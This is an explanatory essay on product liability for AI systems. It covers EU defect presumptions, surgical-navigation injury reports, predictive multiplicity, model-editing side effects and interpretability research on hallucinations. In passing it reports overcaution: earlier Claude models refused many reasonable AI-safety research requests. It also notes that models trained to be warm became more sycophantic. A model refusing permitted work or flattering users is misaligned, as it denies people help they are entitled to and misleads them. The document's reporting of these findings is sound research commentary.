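A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from its data and present them in an understandable form. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. A company can also request evidence from the claimant.

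The directive keeps the old development risks defence for undiscoverable defects. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the company knew. The relevant period extends beyond the launch if the maker can still update the product. The defence would be weak for pale melanomas, because ordinary testing by tumour type would have revealed the problem. States may keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular types of product in the public interest, so the result could differ between countries.

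### Presuming a defect

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive lets them use presumptions to do so. Mondaq's *Defective by design* notes that the EU's Court of Justice had already allowed something similar in a 2017 vaccine case. The table shows how the new presumptions apply to the missed tumour.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | Possible application |
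|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | The maker has the log of the examination but withholds it |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this damage | Defect | The law requires the classifier to log its operation, and it can't |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | Defect | The software attaches another patient's result to the photograph |
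| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Tests prove a defect in detecting pale melanomas, and the missed tumour was pale |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | The patient can't explain the model's output but can show a likely weakness |

A single miss would probably not count as an obvious malfunction. The directive's example of one is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, where nobody would dispute the defect.

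The last presumption is the most important for learned systems. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity and do not require the claimant to explain how an AI system's characteristics make proof harder. But the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the directive doesn't define "likely" as a percentage. It is meant to relax national standards that demand a high degree of probability, so it may change little in countries such as Ireland, where claimants already need to show only that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

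Suppose the classifier misses 40% of pale melanomas and a reasonably trained one would miss 10%. By the attributable-fraction formula, the weakness accounts for 75% of those misses, which should be enough to call it the likely cause of any one of them. A patient who knows only that the classifier missed a tumour has a much weaker argument.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that a model without the weakness also misses the tumour in the patient's photograph. Keeping records can therefore help the maker too.

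### Surgical navigation

Sinus surgeons operate close to the brain and the carotid arteries. Some use a navigation system that shows where their instruments are inside the patient's head. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its system, TruDi. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, compares the reports the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received before and after that change.

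In about three years before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. In about four years afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured, including two who had strokes. Reports rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. If these figures were comparable failure rates, the change would account for 89% of the later events, far above the 50% that courts usually require.

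These counts cannot give a failure rate because nobody has published the number of operations. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt more reports. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns against using these reports to assess changes in rates over time. Many events go unreported, and nobody may have checked whether the device caused the reported ones. The database's public fields include model and lot numbers, but none is specifically for the software version or for whether an AI feature was on.

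The reports also don't separate the AI from the rest of the TruDi system. Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the doctor chooses. An error in an instrument's position could instead come from the tracking equipment or another part of the software. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". Integra is right that the reports don't prove cause, but such a large rise in reports is still a good reason to investigate.

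Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had the same surgeon, Marc Dean. This could indicate a problem with the surgery, but a faulty device that Dean used often would produce the same pattern. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits, which were continuing in February 2026.

Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas trial court to let her question Acclarent under oath to find out whether the surgeon, the person monitoring her nerves or the navigation device had been at fault. Her lawyer said that Dean's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery, while the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The court granted the request. Justice Walker's 2024 opinion in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* overturned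 that order because Ralph had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company outweighed the burden on it. She could still seek evidence, but only after filing a lawsuit.

The European directive might not have helped her at that stage, because it leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. Once she had sued, she could have asked for the company's evidence after showing only that her claim was plausible.

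The most useful evidence would be the patient's scan, the tracking data, the images on the surgeon's screen and the exact software version. Engineers could then replay the operation with the AI features on and off. If the displayed position were wrong only with the AI on, that would be strong evidence against the AI. If the display were correct both times, the surgeon's actions would need closer examination. The injury alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, since surgeons can damage an artery without using a navigation system.

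Outsiders face the same difficulty with Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors. According to at least 16 reports to the FDA, the monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed an abnormality in only one case. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. Medtronic may be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusion without the recordings.

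### When the maker keeps no records

A company that keeps detailed records gives injured people evidence to use against it. Suppose 100 patients each claim €100,000 from a company. With good records, which cost €0.5 million to keep, 40 of them can prove that a defect caused their harm, and the company's total cost is €4.5 million. Without records, only five can prove their case, so the company pays €0.5 million and saves €4 million.

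If courts ruled for every patient when records were missing, the company would pay €10 million, so it would be better off keeping records. This would still be true if courts ruled that way only some of the time, as long as the chance was above about 42%. However, the rule would also make a company without records pay the 60 patients whose harm the defect did not cause, even if it had lost the records by accident.

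US federal courts limit such inferences. They can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a company only if the company should have kept them for litigation and destroyed them, or let them disappear, so that the other side could not use them. The rule does not cover logs that the company never created.

The European directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect when a company withholds its logs or its product lacks the logging that the law requires. But if no law requires logs and the company never kept any, it has nothing to disclose. The patient then has to rely on the presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult, and show that a defect is likely. How well the directive discourages poor record-keeping therefore depends on the logging rules in other laws.

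Those rules must also specify how long companies keep records. Under the directive, people generally have 10 years from a product's launch to sue, or 25 if an injury takes a long time to appear. If a company deletes a log after six months, a patient who learns of a missed tumour a year later can't use it. But storing every medical photograph for 25 years would create a serious privacy risk, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data that companies have tried to anonymise.

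A narrower duty would avoid much of that risk. The clinic could give each patient the photograph, the result and the model's version number, and the maker could keep a working copy of every version it had sold. A patient who later discovered a tumour could have the photograph rerun on the same version, and the maker would not need to hold a central archive of patients' images.

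## Whether the distinction holds for learned systems

By rerunning a photograph on the version the clinic used, a patient can show that the classifier misses the tumour every time, but this doesn't establish whether the miss is a defect or an expected error. There are four arguments that this distinction makes little sense for a system whose behaviour comes from training.

### No specification to depart from

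According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), people do not program Claude directly, and its developers don't understand how it does most of what it does. One argument against the distinction starts from this fact:

1. A defect is a departure from a specification.
2. A specification gives the right output for each input, or a rule for working it out.
3. For most inputs to a learned system, nobody has written either.
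4. Most of the system's outputs therefore depart from nothing, and cannot be defects.

The first premise fits manufacturing defects but is too narrow for other kinds of defect. A court can find a design defect by comparing a product with a safer alternative, and engineers accept that a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is bad.

The third premise is only partly true, because makers do commit themselves in writing. The table shows what three kinds of document settle.

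| Document | Example | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour standard | A chatbot must not encourage self-harm | Whether a particular output breaks a rule | Most ordinary answers, and conflicts between rules |
| Stated use | The classifier is for adults' moles, photographed in a clinic | Which inputs the maker answers for | The right answer for any of them |
| Test threshold | At least 94% of test photographs classified correctly | Whether the overall error rate is acceptable | Which errors are acceptable, and the rate for any type of tumour |

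Rules and performance thresholds together cover fewer cases than they seem to. A rule against false statements applies to every factual answer, but it counts every false answer as a departure from the specification, including those that no model could avoid. A performance threshold can show that a version of a diagnostic classifier is defective, but not whether a single wrong diagnosis is a defect.

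The maker could set more thresholds, but ten types of tumour, six skin tones and five kinds of camera make 300 combinations. At 200 melanomas for each, the maker would need 60,000 photographs, and the list would still omit any combination that nobody had thought of. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, says that some failures appear only once people use a model, despite extensive testing.

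A standard can also come from outside the maker's documents. Cooper and colleagues describe standards of care, the practices that engineers expect of sound work, as a baseline for judging departures. If competent developers normally test skin classifiers on pale moles, a maker that skips this test has departed from the standard, even if its own documents don't mention it.

People may judge a system in hindsight, by a standard they invented after the harm. Courts face the same problem in negligence cases and handle it by asking what a reasonable developer would have done at the time. That test works only where some practice already exists. If a chatbot writes a condolence letter that the family finds too cheerful, "defect" has no clear meaning until somebody sets a standard for such letters.

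### Equally accurate models with different errors

Suppose the maker trains two classifiers, A and B, and each gets 94 of the same 100 photographs right.

| | B is right | B is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A is right | 91 | 3 |
| A is wrong | 3 | 3 |

The maker sells A. If only A misses a patient's tumour, the patient can correctly say that an equally accurate model would have caught it, and the maker can correctly reply that B would have made just as many errors, in other patients. Half of A's six errors were individually avoidable, but the comparison gives no reason to think that the total could have been lower. According to the argument, if the same miss is both avoidable and unavoidable, nobody can sort errors into defects and expected errors.

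Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. A related term, underspecification, means that the training data and test score do not determine which of many possible models training will produce. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) studied the problem in 1,500 models trained on five sets of medical images. For each combination of image set and network design, there were 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer.

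In the main experiments, all but two of the copies were indistinguishable in accuracy from the best copy of their design by the main statistical test, but the copies often disagreed about individual images. At least one of the 50 copies disagreed with the others on 1.2% of images in the most stable combination, which classified blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which classified breast ultrasounds.

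The 50% figure overstates the risk to a patient, because a case counts even if only one model in 50 disagrees, and the ultrasound test had only 156 images. "Equally valid" is also slightly overstated, because a second test, which compared the models image by image, found more differences. For one design trained on abdominal scans, only 12% of the other copies were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images.

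The invented table is realistic in one respect. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, for well-calibrated groups of models, two copies disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. If two yes-or-no classifiers each have an error rate *e* and are both wrong on a share *s* of cases, they disagree on

2(e − s)

of the cases. Setting this equal to *e* gives s = e/2, so the copies should share about half of their errors.

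According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), disagreements between equally accurate models are especially common near the boundary between one answer and another, and disproportionately affect people from minority groups. The paper borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases such as a loan that one model refuses and an equally accurate one would grant.

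The same thing happens when a maker replaces one model with another. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) relates multiplicity to predictive churn, which measures how an updated model's answers differ from its predecessor's. If the maker replaced A with B, accuracy would stay at 94%, but B would be wrong about three patients in every 100 whom A would have got right.

Lockfisch and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they moved to a larger network for chest X-rays. Average accuracy barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but on about 5% of the images the 50 copies went from disagreeing to unanimous, or the reverse. *Beyond Learning* (2026) similarly warns that an update can make a language model worse at tasks it used to handle reliably, even as its overall benchmark scores improve.

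Having more than one answer does not make the distinction contradictory, because the patient's claim is about a single output and the maker's is about a rate. A finding about one can be true without conflicting with the other, provided it is clear which one it addresses.

The maker's defence is weaker than it looks, though, because a second model can also help find errors. If the clinic ran both A and B and sent every disagreement to a doctor, the doctor would see 6 patients in 100. The two models would decide the other 94 and get 3 wrong, or 3.2%. A maker that could run both at little cost would need to justify selling A alone.

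Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten models that answered only when all the models in the group agreed. The groups were generally more accurate on the cases they answered, but answered fewer. Requiring agreement could not prevent an error when every model made the same mistake, as happened with some of the chest X-rays.

Lockfisch and colleagues also argue that patients have a right to treatment that is not arbitrary, so a diagnosis should not depend on a random starting value. But diagnoses already depend on which doctor is on duty, so arbitrariness alone seems a weak reason to call a classifier defective. The case for calling it defective is stronger if the maker could have flagged the doubtful diagnosis and chose not to.

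### Repairs that move errors

People call a flaw a defect partly because they expect a remedy. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so changing them to correct one output can make others worse. If every repair only moved the errors elsewhere, there would be no remedy, and calling any of a network's weaknesses a defect would be pointless.

Some of the evidence on model editing, which changes a network to correct particular outputs without full retraining, is discouraging. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) tested the effect of accumulated edits on models that write software, using a series of changes to the programming interfaces they rely on. Before the edits, the models solved every task in the main test within five attempts. After editing with most methods, they solved almost none, and their performance on unrelated tasks was also severely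 damaged. The best method was GRACE, which stores its corrections separately from the network's original parameters. With GRACE, the models solved 52% to 58% of the edited tasks and 81% to 95% of the unrelated ones.

Repairs may not last, either. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) looked at fine-tuning, a further round of training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose. After researchers edited 1,000 facts in the language model Llama 2, it scored 71% on a test of whether it gave the new answers, but 53% after fine-tuning. A maker that corrects a falsehood could therefore bring it back with a later, unrelated update.

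Changing a model's manner can affect its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warmer became less reliable and more sycophantic. The instructions for making answers warmer said to preserve every factual detail, so the loss of reliability is hard to attribute to deliberate errors in the rewritten answers.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's tests, describes a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research. The company's earlier 4.5 models refused about 60% of them, apparently because the wording resembled attempts at misuse. Opus 4.6 refused 14%, so this side effect was largely repairable.

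*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) offers the most useful comparison because it applied several repairs to the same flaw. The model it studied classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. On jets that researchers had modified, the model's efficiency (the share of the wanted jets it identified) fell from 80% to 54%. Three methods each restored it to 78% or 79%, but they differed in how well they preserved the model's response to physically meaningful changes in a jet.

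| Repair | Efficiency afterwards | Response compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | Unchanged |
| Weight-space programming | 78–79% | Within 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 79% | 90% |
| Edit based on the network's internal features | 78–79% | 78% |

The results undermine the claim that repairs only replace some errors with others. Side effects are common, but their size depends on the method, and one repair here had almost none. A maker can also add a filter or restrict the product's use without changing the network. Even a repair with side effects can be worthwhile. One retrained classifier caught five more melanomas but missed two that the old one had caught.

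The side effects of a repair are hard to measure. Fine-tuning the jet model changed its accuracy on unmodified jets by only 0.01 percentage points, so a maker that checked accuracy alone would have concluded that the repair was harmless. Showing that a flaw was fixable requires testing other behaviour as well as the flaw itself.

### Mechanisms behind apparent noise

The remaining argument pulls in the opposite direction, because it would turn every error into a defect:

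1. People call an error "expected" when nobody can find a particular cause for it.
2. A neural network's outputs result from definite calculations, so every error has a cause.
3. Researchers are learning to trace those causes.
4. "Expected error" is therefore only a name for causes that nobody has found yet.

The best-known evidence for the third step comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of "features", units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced an answer, then checked this by switching some of them on or off in the real model.

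Researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for familiar names and known answers suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't trigger that suppression, so the model answers that it cannot find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

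The same mechanism explained a false answer that arose without interference. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, although the model did not have the answer. When the researchers strongly suppressed those features, the model eventually declined to answer.

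This is good evidence that one hallucination had a specific mechanism, but not that most hallucinations do. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they publish are successes. They also had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

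#### Later evidence on false answers

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) extends the idea from names to individual facts. It reports that signals inside a model indicate, before the model answers, whether it can recall a given fact. Such signals could help in a case like Karpathy's, where the name is familiar but the model can't recall the fact.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of hallucinations in single neurons, the smallest units of a network. In six models, they found that a set of fewer than one in 1,000 neurons could predict false answers, usually much better than the same number of random neurons. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception on questions about things that don't exist, where the chosen neurons did worse than random ones.

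Increasing the activity of these neurons also made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objection and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply. If so, suppressing them to prevent hallucinations would also change these other behaviours.

A re-examination supported the prediction but not the idea of a precise location. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that 19 of 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so the method could have picked others instead. Switching off nine of them in one model lowered its accuracy slightly, from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas a repair should have raised it. Switching off random neurons from the same layers gave an accuracy of 48.2%, so much of the drop may have had little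 to do with which neurons were selected.

Some false answers may leave no distinctive trace inside the model. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago. The association can produce a true answer about where he studied or a false one about where he was born. They found that the model's internal process was much the same in both cases.

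Detection methods worked badly on false answers that came from strong associations. The study scored detectors by the chance that they rate a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 50%. For a Llama model, detectors scored 48% to 69% on these answers and 86% to 93% on other false answers. Training the model to decline worked on 33% of the false answers that came from strong associations and 82% of the others.

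Strong associations accounted for about 16% of the Llama model's false answers overall, but about 29% on the most popular subjects, which people are presumably more likely to ask about. Another reason for caution is that features that seemed to show whether a question was answerable transferred inconsistently between sets of questions (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*).

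#### When a mechanism reveals a defect

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 describes a mistake traced to its cause. During training, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle as 24 but answered 48. The training data gave the wrong answer for that problem, so the model received a higher reward for saying 48. Anthropic traced the output to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model was still reading the question. An observer who saw only the final answer could easily have attributed it to random error, but it came from a wrong label that somebody could correct.

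Tracing can also distinguish failures that look alike. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one case, signals for Russian appeared by the sixth word of the message, so the model seems to have inferred the user's native language. In 2025, Claude had put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, but the cause was a faulty server configuration, so fixing one problem would not have fixed the other.

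*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's work on similar methods for misaligned answers. As the tools improve, investigators should be able to explain more individual outputs.

They still won't show that every error is a defect, because the first premise is mistaken. Correct answers have mechanisms too, and the features that misfired for Karpathy also let the model answer about Jordan. An expected error is one that no acceptable change would have removed, whether or not anybody can explain it. Knowing the mechanism matters when it leads to a change that removes the error without changing the good behaviour. Correcting the label on the triangle problem would do that, but nobody has shown that a change to the "known" features would.

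### A weaker distinction

These arguments refute the idea that every error is permanently either a defect or an expected error. They are compatible with a weaker distinction, under which a harmful output is due to a defect if some available change would have prevented it without doing more harm elsewhere. Whether such a change exists depends on four choices.

| Choice | What it fixes | Effect on the missed tumour |
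|---|---|---|
| Level | Whether the finding concerns one output or a rate | Classifier B would have caught this tumour, but would have made as many errors overall |
| Date | Whose knowledge and tools count | A repair may be impossible at the sale and routine two years later |
| Budget | How much money, delay and new error a repair may cost | Retraining may be affordable when a doctor's check of every photograph is not |
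| Scope | The uses the maker permits | A weakness with pale moles causes no misses if clinics may not use the system on them |

One objection is that each side will choose the measures that favor it. A company could, for instance, answer a complaint about one output by citing the system's overall error rate. The remedy is to require the company to state its choices before it sees the results, and to keep to them.

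A finding about a classifier can be right or wrong even though it depends on four choices. Similarly, whether a bridge is strong enough depends on the traffic it is meant to carry, but once somebody has specified the traffic, engineers can get the answer right or wrong.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the classifier misses many pale melanomas, and the only way to improve it is to collect a new set of photographs for $10 billion. That would prevent 500 misses over the product's life, at $20 million each. Few people would call it a defect that the maker didn't do this. But the maker may have the cheaper option of excluding pale moles, which cost $2,000 for each miss avoided in the earlier comparison of designs. If the maker could do that and still sold the system for all moles, the defect is in the permitted scope. If patients had no other way to get an examination and were better off with the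 system than without it, the misses would be expected errors.

"Ruinous" can also mean that the repair would bankrupt the maker. A $5 million repair that prevents 500 misses costs $10,000 per miss prevented, which is cheap for what it achieves, even if a small company cannot afford it. The budget should therefore depend on the harm that the repair prevents. Otherwise, whether the same classifier counted as defective would depend on how rich its seller was.

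If a system misses a patient's tumour in March 2026, and a year later researchers publish a training method that would have prevented the error, it is still an expected error by the standards of 2026. A patient harmed in 2028 by a copy that the maker had left unrepaired would have a much better claim, because the flaw could by then have been fixed. A court that treats avoidability as irrelevant, as the English court did with infected blood, could compensate both patients without deciding whether either error could have been avoided.

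The late date of a repair protects the maker only if the repair needed a method that did not exist in 2026. If it needed only more photographs of pale melanomas, which any hospital could have supplied, the repair was available all along. Likewise, when investigators trace an error to a wrong label years later, the tracing tool may be new, but the labels could have been checked from the start.

A clinic with 1,000 patients replaces its old classifier with a new one that has a lower total error rate, but the new classifier's errors fall on one group.

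| | Errors among 900 patients in the majority | Errors among 100 patients in the minority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 54 (6%) | 6 (6%) | 60 (6%) |
| New classifier | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 48 (4.8%) |

The new classifier makes fewer errors overall but five times as many on minority patients. If the clinic can tell which group a patient belongs to, and may lawfully use that information, it can keep the old classifier for the minority and use the new one for everyone else, which would leave 24 errors. When such an easy alternative is available, using the new classifier on minority patients is a defect, even though total errors fell.

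If the clinic cannot tell the groups apart, it has to weigh 12 fewer errors overall against 24 more in the minority. It cannot settle by calculation whether the total or the group's rate should count. Multiplicity may make this choice unnecessary, however. When several models are similarly accurate, developers can choose among them for fairness without giving up accuracy, according to *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. If the maker trained 50 copies and one of them made 48 errors in total but only 10 in the minority, the extra 20 errors in the minority could have been avoided without reducing overall accuracy. A maker that never compared the copies by group would not know whether such a copy existed.

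Cooper and colleagues ask whether a company in this position is accountable to the whole group for the higher risk, or only to the members it harmed. The figures in the table are enough to support the group's complaint about its error rate, but a member who received a wrong diagnosis is complaining about one output. By the attributable-fraction formula, the switch accounts for 24 of the 30 errors in the minority, or 80%. Running that patient's photograph through the old classifier would show whether their error was one of the 24.
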